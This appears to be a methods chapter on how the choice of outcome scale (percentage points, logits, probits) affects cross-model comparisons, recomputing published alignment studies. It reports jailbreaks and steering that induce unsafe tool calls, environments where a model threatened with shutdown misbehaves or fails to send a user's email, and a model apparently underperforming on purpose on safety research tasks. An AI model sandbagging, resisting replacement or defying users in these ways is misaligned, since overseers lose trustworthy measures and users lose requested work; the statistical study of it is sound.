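A failure shows that the three models do not all share the same set of effects, but it does not show which model differs. In the second table, for any two of the three models, there is still a scale on which their effects are equal, so which pair appears to differ depends on the scale.

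The double cancellation test needs at least three models and three strengths. With only two models, extra strengths only add chances to find one interval inside another. Larger designs contain many three-by-three tables (100 for five models and five strengths), and a true failure in any one of them rules out a common scale. A common scale also requires larger tables to meet similar conditions that involve more cells, so a design can pass every double cancellation test and still have no common scale.

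Even in a three-by-three table, passing the double cancellation test is weak evidence. If the nine rates are all different and rise along every row and column, they can occur in 42 orders, and only 6 of those violate double cancellation. The test would therefore miss many real differences between models.

Each strength must also be equivalent across models. An instruction can be worded identically for every model, but steering vectors need a common unit. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of how three language models judge moral questions, Shi (2026) multiplied a steering vector by 60 in Qwen and by 2 in Llama so that the added vector would be equally large relative to each model's own activations. If relative size is the wrong unit, double cancellation could fail just because the strengths do not match across models.

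### A statistical test for removable interactions

Double cancellation, like the interval rule, applies to true rates. With 100 trials per cell, the 5-point gap that makes the second table fail has a standard error of 7 points. A researcher who specified this comparison in advance could test each of its three orderings at the 5% level and require all three to be significant. If the rates in the table were the true ones, about 1,600 trials per cell would give an 80% chance of meeting that requirement. A researcher who searches 100 subtables for a failure also has to correct for multiple testing.

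Dunn and Anderson (2024), in *The monotonic linear model*, present a statistical procedure for deciding whether, and to what extent, an interaction is removable. They think the lack of one explains why few researchers took up Loftus's distinction. For models and strengths, the monotonic linear model is

rate = f(m(model) + s(strength)),

where f can be any increasing function. A logistic regression without a product term is the special case in which f is the logistic curve. Leaving f open means that a poor fit counts against every increasing scale at once. An older method, described in *Analysis of Factorial Experiments by Estimating Monotone Transformations of the Data*, searches for the increasing transformation that leaves the smallest squared error after the additive effects have been removed.

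Such a test measures how far the observed rates would have to move before some increasing scale could make the effects equal. In the second table, moving the 50% up and the 55% down until they cross at 52.5% is enough. The researcher then compares this adjustment with those that sampling error would require if a common scale existed, for example by simulating many experiments from the adjusted rates. With 100 trials per cell, the adjustment is unremarkable, but with 2,000 the gap between the two observed rates is about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. For yes/no data, *ConjointChecks* (Domingue, 2024) provides software that tests double cancellation and the simpler requirement that rows and columns keep their order, while allowing for measurement error.

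With enough conditions, researchers can also estimate the curve. Dunn and Anderson (2023), in *Measurement of memory*, applied their algorithm to experiments in which people studied items one, two or four times and later tried to recognize them. The threshold account fits this task well, because a person calls an item old when its familiarity exceeds a cutoff. They report that the algorithm recovers the shape of the noise when this account is true but not when other accounts are, which suggests that it can expose a wrong model. *A shift representable signal detection model of recognition memory* describes the recovered shape as skewed to the left and close to an extreme value distribution rather than a normal one. Under that distribution, effects add up on the complementary log-log scale if one counts the items people failed to recognize, so probits would be the wrong unit. An experiment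 with many strengths and several language models could estimate the curve for harmful answers in the same way, but would need far more conditions than most published comparisons have.

A good fit to an additive model after rescaling cannot show whether an instruction adds to a propensity or multiplies it. Birnbaum (1982) points out that if the true process multiplies the factors, a change of scale will still produce additivity, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Data near a floor also provide little evidence, because cells that are all at 0% are tied, which leaves no order to test.

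A rescaling procedure can be too flexible. Birnbaum notes that a procedure Carterette and Anderson advocated in 1979 would remove an interaction that clearly violates independence, which requires the conditions on one factor to keep the same order at every level of the other. Fitting a separate curve to each language model would also be too flexible, because a researcher could then attribute any difference between the models to the measurement scale, as long as the instruction worked in the same direction in all of them. But if the curves do differ, a test that assumes one curve can reject a common scale even when the instruction shifts every model's propensity equally. The curves could differ, for instance, because a judge misreads one model's answers more often.

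### Starting from the same rate

When two models have the same baseline rate, g(baseline) is the same number for both and drops out of the interaction. What remains is

g(treated A) − g(treated B),

and its sign is the same for every increasing g. If both models start at 40% and the intervention takes A to 20% and B to 30%, A has the larger effect on every such scale. Only the size of the advantage varies. A's fall is 2.0 times B's in percentage points and 2.2 times B's in logits.

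True baselines are never exactly equal, so a design that relies on equal baselines is a borderline case. If A's true baseline were 39%, a scale could remove the interaction, but only by making the one point between 39% and 40% as long as the ten points between 20% and 30%. A small deliberate mismatch is safer. If a pilot study suggests that A responds more, the researcher can choose prompts that give A a baseline of, say, 43%. A's interval then strictly contains B's, and the conclusion no longer depends on an exact tie.

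When an experiment tests several intervention strengths, the researcher can also compare how strong the intervention must be to lower each model's rate from 40% to 20%. Model A might need a steering vector half the relative size that model B needs. Changing the outcome scale can't affect this result, because both models move between the same two rates, but the result does depend on how the researcher measures strength.

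Research on learning has long faced the problem that matching addresses. Wagenmakers and colleagues cite a debate, running from 1963 into the 1990s, about whether people forget faster or slower when they have learned the material better. In their example, people study words either five times or once, and recall falls by the same amount in both groups over two days. They assume that the chance of recall is 1 − exp(−(I/50)⁶), where I is the information in memory. If recall falls from 95% to 65% for the five-time group and from 60% to 30% for the one-time group, the first group loses 9.6 units of information and the second loses 7.2.

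The two groups start from different levels, so the conclusion depends on the curve. If an experimenter instead kept presenting the words until each group recalled 60%, the group that recalled fewer words two days later would have lost more on every increasing curve that applies to both. But the groups would then have had different amounts of practice, and matching language models usually creates a similar problem.

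### How matching can create an effect

A researcher can raise a well-behaved model's baseline by keeping only the prompts on which it misbehaved in a pilot run. Suppose model B has a true rate of harmful answers of 5% on each of 1,000 prompts. The researcher runs every prompt ten times and keeps those with at least two harmful answers. About 86 prompts will qualify by luck, and their average pilot rate will be 21.5%. Model A has a true rate of 21.5% and needs no selection, so the baselines appear to match.

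If the researcher then adds an instruction that does nothing, model A stays at 21.5%, while B returns to its true rate of 5%. The instruction appears to work only on B, and because the baselines look equal, no increasing transformation of the scale removes the difference. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for extreme scores to score closer to the average when measured again. The researcher can avoid the error by using the pilot only to choose prompts and measuring the baseline again with fresh answers. B's new baseline would be 5%, and the researcher would see that the match had failed.

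Fresh answers don't help if each model has its own prompts. A well-trained model may need elaborate role-play to reach a 40% baseline, while another model reaches it on plain requests. If an instruction works less well on the first model, that may be because such instructions work less well against role-play. Testing both models on both kinds of prompt would separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, but the baselines would no longer be equal. Using only prompts on which both models have middling rates avoids this problem, but such prompts may be rare and unlike those that users send. Two models with the same average may also respond differently to an equal shift if their rates vary differently from prompt to prompt.

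Tuning a test until it produces the behaviour is a subtler form of selection. Järviniemi and colleagues call the result circular analysis and describe how it might occur in their own field. Researchers build an environment in which a model is threatened with shutdown, find that it does nothing wrong, and revise the environment until it misbehaves. They then remove the threat and find that the model misbehaves less. They might conclude that the model was acting to preserve itself. But they chose the wording because it produced misbehaviour when the threat was present, so almost any change to that version would probably lower the rate.

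Collecting more samples would not solve this, because the tuned wording may really produce more misbehaviour in that exact version. The problem is that only one side of the comparison was tuned. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested their revisions on random combinations of the factors they were studying, and looked for ones that raised the average rate of misbehaviour over all combinations. They also chose at random which models to test the revisions on. They think these steps make their results more comparable between models, but say it is hard to assess how well the steps worked. It is also unclear, they say, how far results from environments optimized to produce misbehaviour apply to more natural ones.

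These precautions conflict with matching, since matching baselines means tuning the prompts to one model in one condition. The model that needed the most tuning will tend to improve most when anything changes, even if the change is only a useless added instruction. A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing the prompts without any added instruction, then comparing the safety instruction with a neutral one of similar length. The researcher has tuned the prompts to neither condition, so part of the drop caused by tuning should affect both. The baselines that need to match are then the rates with the neutral instruction.

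### Token log-odds as an outcome

Where a yes/no rate hardly changes, researchers can sometimes use the model's probabilities instead. Shi asked models whether an action was acceptable, then added up the next-token probabilities of "Acceptable" and "Yes", and separately those of "Unacceptable" and "No", including versions with and without capitals. The outcome was the logarithm of the first sum minus the logarithm of the second. Shi chose this measure because the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the benchmark examples, where changes in probability would be negligible.

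Steering Qwen along a direction associated with rule-based or consequence-based questions had a large effect on the average log-odds, changing it by between 0.6 and 2.9 depending on the type of question. The share of correct judgments rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%, or about 9 more correct answers out of 240. These results are compatible because a large change in log-odds can leave the answer unchanged. A probability of 0.1 corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2, so if a model answers with its most probable option, a question that starts below that probability needs a rise of more than 2.2 before the answer changes.

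Almost any change to a model's activations will shift the log-odds, so it is more useful to compare a steering effect with the effect of a random change of equal size than with zero. At a lower steering strength, Shi's direction moved the log-odds by 1.7 on average, ignoring sign, while two random directions of the same length moved them by 0.78 and 0.64.

The extra sensitivity has two sources. Reading a token probability directly avoids the sampling error of repeated answers, so a fall from 0.1% to 0.04% is visible without tens of thousands of trials. Converting the probability to log-odds adds no information and only gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A cross-model comparison in token log-odds therefore still depends on the choice of the logit scale. Exact probabilities also let researchers match two models' baselines on a prompt without regression to the mean from sampling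 error, although the problems of tuned and differing prompts remain.

When averaged over prompts, the log-odds and the rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 50% to 30% on one prompt and raises it from 0.1% to 1% on another. The average log-odds rise by 0.73, which suggests the intervention made the model worse, but the average rate falls from about 25% to 15.5%. An operator who expects equal numbers of the two prompts should prefer the treated model.

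The chosen tokens may also have little to do with what the model writes. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.2% and "No" has 0.1%, the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are 0.69, although 99.7% of answers begin with something else. Researchers can check for this by reporting the total probability of the tokens they count. Even a reliable first token may be a poor guide to a long answer, since a model can begin with "Sure" and then refuse, or give a warning and then comply. To use token log-odds as evidence about harmful behaviour, researchers have to sample full answers on at least some of the prompts and check that the log-odds correlate with the behaviour in those answers, separately for each model and with and without the intervention.

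## Published alignment comparisons recomputed on other scales

If a study reports the four counts, a reader can check in a few minutes whether its conclusion depends on the scale, although it is too late to match the baselines or add more strengths of the intervention. The comparisons below come from studies with usable counts or rates and illustrate different outcomes, so they can't be used to estimate how often published conclusions depend on the scale.

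### A procedure for rechecking a comparison

1. Recover the number of trials and the number of cases in all four cells. If a paper gives only rates, multiply each rate by the number of trials and round.
2. Check what the counts mean. The scoring and the number of attempts should be the same in all cells, the researchers should actually have applied the intervention to both models, and none of the rates should sit at a floor or ceiling.
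3. Put the four rates in order and apply the interval rule. If the interaction is nonremovable, test whether the data establish the signs or orderings on which this depends.
4. Compute the interaction on several scales, with an interval for each.
5. Report all the results, and state whether they support a claim about the number of events, about propensity, or about neither.

For the intervals, each cell with rate p and n trials contributes a variance of p(1 − p)/n times the square of the scale's slope at p.

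| Scale | Variance contributed by one cell |
|---|---|
| Rate (multiply the standard error by 100 for points) | p(1 − p)/n |
| Log ratio | (1 − p)/(np) |
| Logit | 1/(np(1 − p)) |
| Probit | p(1 − p)/(nφ²) |

φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the probit of p. The interaction's variance is the sum of the four cell variances, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. These formulas assume independent trials. If a benchmark reuses each scenario many times, the researcher should resample whole scenarios instead. If a cell has a count of zero, the last three formulas fail and the researcher can only put a bound on the effect.

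### Steering six models towards and away from unsafe tool calls

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested activation steering on six models that can call software tools, using requests from *Lumen-bench*, the benchmark of unethical office tasks described earlier. They estimated a direction in each smaller model's activations that was associated with unsafe tool calls. For each larger model, they used a linear map fitted on harmless requests to convert the direction from its smaller counterpart.

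They then tried to induce unsafe calls by adding the direction while the system prompt told the model to refuse unethical requests, and to suppress unsafe calls by subtracting it under a neutral prompt. Each condition had 800 responses, with four samples for each of 40 scenarios in each of five languages. The denominators below are smaller where the judge gave no valid label.

| Model | Inducing unsafe calls | Suppressing unsafe calls |
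|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0/800 to 609/796 | Not applied |
| Ministral-3-8B | 23/800 to 73/798 | 165/800 to 117/799 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 426/790 to 585/798 | 547/787 to 338/790 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0/800 to 605/796 | Not applied |
| Ministral-3-14B | 6/800 to 35/800 | 148/797 to 87/800 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35/800 to 255/800 | 383/792 to 104/799 |

Bonás and colleagues report effects in percentage points (pp) and describe transfer as uneven. In the larger models, the converted directions raised unsafe calls "by 76.01, 3.62, and 27.50 pp" for Qwen, Ministral and Llama, respectively.

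**Qwen3.5-27B against Llama-3.1-70B.** Qwen's rise is larger than Llama's on every scale, because Qwen's rate rose from 0% to 76.0%, a range that contains Llama's rise from 4.4% to 31.9%. Llama's rise is 2.3 logits or 1.2 probits. Qwen's has no finite estimate on those scales because its baseline was 0%, but even if its true baseline were 0.46%, the upper 95% limit for 0 out of 800, its rise would be 6.5 logits or 3.3 probits.

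Containment requires Qwen's baseline to be lower than Llama's. For these 40 scenarios it almost certainly is, since Qwen made 0 unsafe calls and Llama made 35. The evidence is weaker for new scenarios, because the 40 form only 19 groups of related requests and Llama's unsafe calls may have come from a few of those groups.

The ranking of the two models holds on every scale, but it depends on how the steering direction was obtained. When the researchers estimated a direction within each larger model instead of converting it from the smaller one, steering raised unsafe calls by 0.88 points in Qwen and 76.82 in Llama, which reverses the ranking. The models were also steered at different strengths. For each model, the researchers chose the smallest strength that came close to the best result on a development set without much harm to legitimate tool use. With the converted direction, this was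 8 for Qwen and 4 for Llama, in units based on the spread of each model's own activations. The comparison therefore shows which steering procedure had more effect at its chosen strength, not which model is easier to steer.

**Ministral-3-8B against Llama-3.1-8B.** Which model shows the larger effect depends on the scale. Inducing unsafe calls raised Ministral's rate from 2.9% to 9.1% and Llama's from 53.9% to 73.3%. These two ranges are far apart, so changing the scale can remove or reverse the interaction.

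| Scale | Ministral | Llama | Llama minus Ministral, independent responses | Allowing for related scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 6.3 | 19.4 | 13.1 (7.9 to 18.3) | −1.1 to 27.3 |
| Log ratio | 1.16 | 0.31 | −0.85 (−1.32 to −0.39) | −1.74 to 0.04 |
| Logit | 1.22 | 0.85 | −0.37 (−0.89 to 0.15) | −1.46 to 0.72 |
| Probit | 0.57 | 0.52 | −0.04 (−0.29 to 0.21) | −0.59 to 0.51 |

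If all responses were independent, the effect would be significantly larger in Llama in percentage points, significantly larger in Ministral on the log ratio scale, and not significantly different on the logit and probit scales. The last column roughly corrects for dependence between responses. *PRISM* reports an interval for each model's effect, computed by resampling whole groups of scenarios. This interval is 1.9 times as wide as the one for independent responses for Ministral, and 2.9 times as wide for Llama. Multiplying the standard errors by these factors makes the interval for the difference between models include zero on all four scales. The correction ignores that both models answered the same requests, and it assumes the factors are the same on every scale. But it suggests that 19 groups are too few to settle which effect is larger on any of these scales.

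**Ministral-3-14B against Llama-3.1-70B.** When the researchers intervened to suppress unsafe calls, the rate of such calls fell from 18.6% to 10.9% in Ministral and from 48.4% to 13.0% in Llama. Neither model's before-to-after interval contains the other's, so some increasing scale would make Ministral's fall larger. On the usual scales, Llama's fall is consistently larger, and the difference remains after the same rough correction for related scenarios.

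| Scale | Ministral's fall | Llama's fall | Difference (corrected 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7.7 | 35.3 | 27.6 (14.8 to 40.5) |
| Log ratio | 0.54 | 1.31 | 0.78 (0.12 to 1.44) |
| Logit | 0.63 | 1.83 | 1.21 (0.39 to 2.03) |
| Probit | 0.34 | 1.08 | 0.75 (0.29 to 1.20) |

The choice of judge is a bigger concern than the choice of scale. When Bonás and colleagues rescored the larger Llama's responses with other judges, the estimated reduction ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points. Two of the judges disagreed on 59% of the 952 responses they examined, and there are no human labels to show which was right. The intervals in the table don't include error from the judge, which may be the largest source of error.

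**Suppression in the two Qwen models.** The published table lists a change of 0.00 points for both models, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, but the researchers explain in the caption that they never applied suppression to either one. Neither model made any relevant tool calls in 340 development trials, so the selection rule had nothing to reduce and chose a strength of zero. The "treated" row therefore repeats the baseline responses, with 19 unsafe calls out of 800 for the smaller model and 8 out of 800 for the larger one. The zeros are not evidence that suppression doesn't work on Qwen, and the comparison with Llama is undecidable on every scale. Even if suppression had eliminated every unsafe call, the larger Qwen's rate would have fallen by only 1 percentage point.

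### How far from linear a scale must be

Some removable interactions disappear after a mild change of scale, and others only after an extreme one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, the study of wellbeing scales mentioned earlier, provides a way to measure how far from linear a scale must be to overturn a result.

Take a question with K possible answers, such as life satisfaction from 0 to 10. A transformation assigns a new position to each answer, leaving K − 1 gaps between neighbours. Rescale the gaps so that they add up to 1. On a linear scale they are all equal. The cost of a transformation is

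C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible),

where the largest possible value is √(K − 2)/(K − 1). C is 0 for equal gaps, and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. A researcher then looks for the transformation with the lowest C that reverses the result.

To find out which values of C are realistic, the study asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to set sliders to show how far apart they thought the answers were. The average C was between 0.15 and 0.20. The study then reproduced 28,522 coefficients from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Transformations with C in that range could reverse the sign of about 25% of them, and unrestricted increasing transformations about 60%. Among the papers' main estimates that had been significant at the 5% level, reversals at plausible values of C were very rare. The relative sizes of effects were much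 less stable than their signs. A claim that an intervention works better on one model than on another is about relative sizes, so the reassuring result for signs doesn't apply to it.

One can adapt the method to rates by cutting the range from 0% to 100% into ten equal steps, as on an 11-point scale. For each step, take the share that model A's change covers and subtract the share that model B's change covers. Let m be the mean of these ten differences and s their standard deviation. The study's formula for the least costly reversal then becomes

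C = |m| / (3s),

provided that no step has to shrink below zero. At this cost the two effects are equal, and any further distortion in the same direction reverses them.

In the comparison of Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on inducing unsafe calls, m is 0.131 and s is 0.412, which gives a cost of 0.11. The required scale makes the step from 0% to 10% about 60% longer and reduces the step from 60% to 70% to a third of its length. The average respondent showed more distortion than this, so the ranking in percentage points is fragile.

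The simple formula would make two steps slightly negative for suppressing them in Ministral-3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B. Setting those steps to zero and solving again gives 0.21, which is barely above the range for wellbeing scales. But this requires an absurd scale that gives the interval from 20% to 40% no length, so a model making unsafe calls 40% of the time would have the same propensity as one making them 20% of the time.

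C can be this low because it doesn't depend on which steps a scale stretches. That is reasonable when nobody knows the shape of the curve. For rates, the usual candidates are smooth curves that stretch the extremes, and C is high for these. Over the full range from 0% to 100%, the logit puts nearly all its length into the lowest and highest steps, half in each, so its C approaches 0.67. For the log ratio, C approaches 1. The benchmark of 0.15 to 0.20, which describes how people use a satisfaction scale, would rule out both.

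C is therefore better for ranking comparisons by fragility than for deciding which scales are plausible, which the earlier stretching check tests more directly. In the suppression example, only Llama covers the 29.8 points from 18.6% to 48.4%, and only Ministral covers the 2.1 points from 10.9% to 13.0%. A scale that makes the effects equal therefore has to stretch each point in Ministral's range about 14 times as much as each point in Llama's. The logit stretches it about 2.0 times as much, and the log ratio about 2.6 times. A critic who attributes this difference to the choice of scale needs a reason to prefer a scale that stretches far more unevenly than either of these.

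### Preference training under jailbreaks

Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared several ways of making three models refuse harmful requests in *When Do Model Internals Help?* The strongest was direct preference optimization (DPO), which used 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers to train a model to prefer the safe ones. They tested the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. One jailbreak, AIM, asks the model to play an unscrupulous character.

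The published tables give rates for about 313 prompts per cell, so a reader can recover the counts. Under AIM, DPO reduced the number of harmful answers by 52 in each model, from 52 to 0 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 73 to 21 in Qwen2.5-14B.

| Scale | Fall in Llama-3.1-8B | Fall in Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Log ratio | At least 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Logit | At least 2.8 | 1.4 |
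| Probit | At least 1.3 | 0.8 |

The bounds for Llama use its observed baseline and a treated rate of 1.2%, the upper 95% limit for 0 out of 313. An operator could say that DPO prevented the same number of harmful answers per request in both models. On the other scales, DPO had a clearly larger effect on Llama. Guan and colleagues make no claim about this pair of models. They report averages over all three models, such as a fall under AIM from 41.1% to 2.7%, which don't show the difference between these two.

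The researchers compare how well two safeguards survive further training: DPO and Flow, a steering method that learns to move activations typical of unsafe answers towards those typical of safe ones. After installing each safeguard, they trained the models on 20,000 examples of ordinary instructions. With a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, the average rate of harmful answers rose from 1.7% to 14.9% with DPO and from 19.8% to 35.8% with Flow. The researchers call these increases, which they report as 13.2 and 15.9 percentage points, "comparable".

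In logits, the increases are 2.3 for DPO and 0.8 for Flow. When the models are compared individually, Flow has the larger increase in percentage points in two of the three, but DPO has the larger increase in logits in all three. The logit estimates for DPO are based on very few cases in two of the models, which had given 1 and 0 harmful answers before the further training. In Qwen2.5-14B, which had given 15, the logit increases are 1.1 for DPO and 0.8 for Flow, a difference well within sampling error.

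"Comparable" accurately describes the number of harmful answers that the further training added. But similar increases don't show that the two safeguards are equally durable, which would require a scale for durability. For an operator choosing between them, the final rates matter more, and DPO's is still less than half of Flow's.

With Flow in place, further training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers under AIM from 48 to 31 but raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 37 to 290. Because these effects have opposite directions, no increasing scale can make them equal. The evidence for Llama's fall is modest, at 5.4 percentage points with an interval from 0.2 to 10.6 if the responses are independent. When the researchers applied Flow at layer 8 instead of layer 16, the same training raised Llama's rate from 7.7% to 71.2%. Since the direction of Llama's change depends on the layer, it would be a mistake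 to attribute the contrast with Qwen to the Llama family.

Without any jailbreak, harmful answers are too rare to settle the comparison. DPO reduced them from 6 to 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen2.5-14B gave 1 both before and after. The odds ratio is 0.50 for Llama, with an interval from 0.12 to 2.0, and 1.0 for Qwen, with an approximate interval from 0.06 to 16. In logits, the data are compatible with almost any ranking of the two effects. They are more informative in percentage points, where Llama's reduction was 1.0 point larger, with an interval from 3.0 points in Llama's favour to 1.1 in Qwen's. An operator can conclude that DPO prevented few harmful answers to plain requests in either model, since there were hardly any to prevent.

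Even the few answers flagged as harmful may be errors by the automatic judge. An author checked 624 responses to the two jailbreaks by hand and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 6 of the 258 safe ones, or 2.3%, which is higher than all four rates in this comparison. The judge may make fewer errors on plain requests, but with so few answers flagged, the researchers would need to read each one to confirm that it is harmful.

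### Goal conflict in more capable models

Järviniemi and colleagues, whose argument for odds ratios came up earlier, ran the largest cross-model comparison considered here, a study of unsanctioned behaviour. They registered their plan in advance. Of the 12 features they varied, six were strategic, meaning they should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. Examples are a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its assigned goal and what people at the company want. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions on how independently to act.

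They drew the features independently at random for each of 628,653 samples, so that each feature's effect could be separated from the others. The regression had the form

log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂,

where each c depends on the value of one feature. When the researchers pooled several models and environments, they kept the c terms the same throughout but gave every combination of model and environment its own b. They divided the 23 models into four groups by capability, mostly according to how long a task each model could complete.

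To measure the role of the strategic features, they averaged how much those features improved the regression's fit when added first and when added last, then divided by the improvement from all 12 features. For the 17 models with enough data, the strategic features accounted for slightly over half of that total improvement on average, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. This share showed no clear trend with capability.

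Irrelevant material was one of two individual features whose effects differed notably between models. It increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's, and gave mixed results for OpenAI's. The effects for Anthropic and Meta have opposite signs, so the contrast between them doesn't depend on the logit scale in the way a difference in size would. But each effect is an average of log-odds over environments, so the average rates may not show the contrast.

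The other feature was goal conflict, which had a larger effect in more capable models. Järviniemi and colleagues call this their most consistent trend, while noting substantial variation between models. Their main analysis measures the effect in odds ratios, which can make a model with a lower baseline look more sensitive even if its rate rises by fewer percentage points. The most capable models in the study mostly had lower overall rates than the least capable ones, although the researchers sampled the environments unequally.

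A full check would need separate counts for samples with and without goal conflict. The published table gives only totals for each model and environment, though the researchers have released the transcripts. The totals do allow a partial check in the environment where the researchers found especially large effects. In that environment, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned behaviour is failing to send it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models, failed to send it in 1,326 of 2,498 samples. About 75% of samples had goal conflict, and the researchers report that the Claude 4.5 models practically never failed to send the email without it. Sonnet's failure rate must therefore have risen from about 0% without goal conflict to about 71% with it.

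Llama 4 Scout, one of the least capable models, failed in 261 of 3,413 samples, or 7.6%. Even if all 261 failures came from samples with goal conflict, its failure rate in those samples would be only about 10%. Goal conflict therefore can't have raised Scout's rate by more than about 10 points, so in this environment Sonnet was far more sensitive than Scout in percentage points as well. If Scout's rate without conflict was higher than Sonnet's, both of Scout's rates would lie between Sonnet's two rates, and Sonnet would be more sensitive on every increasing scale.

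The totals give less support to a general link with capability. GPT-5 and o3, which are in the same top group as Sonnet, sent the email in all of their samples (350 for GPT-5 and 869 for o3). Goal conflict therefore had no visible effect on them here, and the large effect looks more like a feature of the Claude 4.5 models than a result of capability.

The size of such effects in logits is also uncertain when the rate without conflict is near zero. The data then show only that the odds ratio is large, and the upper end of its estimated range depends on the prior, the distribution the researchers assumed before seeing the data. Their prior gave the log-odds ratio for a two-valued feature a standard deviation of about 1.4. Sonnet's rise from near zero to 71% implies a log-odds ratio far larger than that, so the prior would lower the estimate in a regression on this environment alone.

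The behaviour may be less alarming than it looks from the numbers. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the Claude models often asked the user for clarification before sending the email. They think greater tension in the company may be a legitimate reason to ask. Changing the scale cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which the models were pursuing a conflicting goal.

### Effects of wording

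Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, report the same contrasts on two scales. They tested 25 models on risky requests written with or without specific context, and with or without an explicit sign of risk. The interaction they measured is between these two prompt features rather than between models, but the scale problem is the same. For refusals, the interaction was 11 percentage points (interval −1 to 27) on one scale and 1.56 logits (interval 1.22 to 1.91) on the other.

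Wang and colleagues found a very clear interaction in logits but no clear interaction in percentage points. The scale may not fully explain this difference, because they calculated the percentage-point interval by resampling and the logit interval from a regression with its own assumptions about repeated measurements. To isolate the effect of the scale, they would need to use the same resampling method for both.

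OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks described as capabilities research, but about 10% when the same kind of work was described as safety research. That gap is 6 percentage points, 0.54 logits or 0.29 probits. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

Whether Sol responded less to the wording depends on its two completion rates. If both lie between Astra's rates of 10% and 16%, Sol responded less on every increasing scale. If Sol's higher rate was only about 2%, a fall of 0.54 logits, as large as Astra's, would take it to 1.2%. A report could fairly describe that difference of less than 1 percentage point as essentially no gap.
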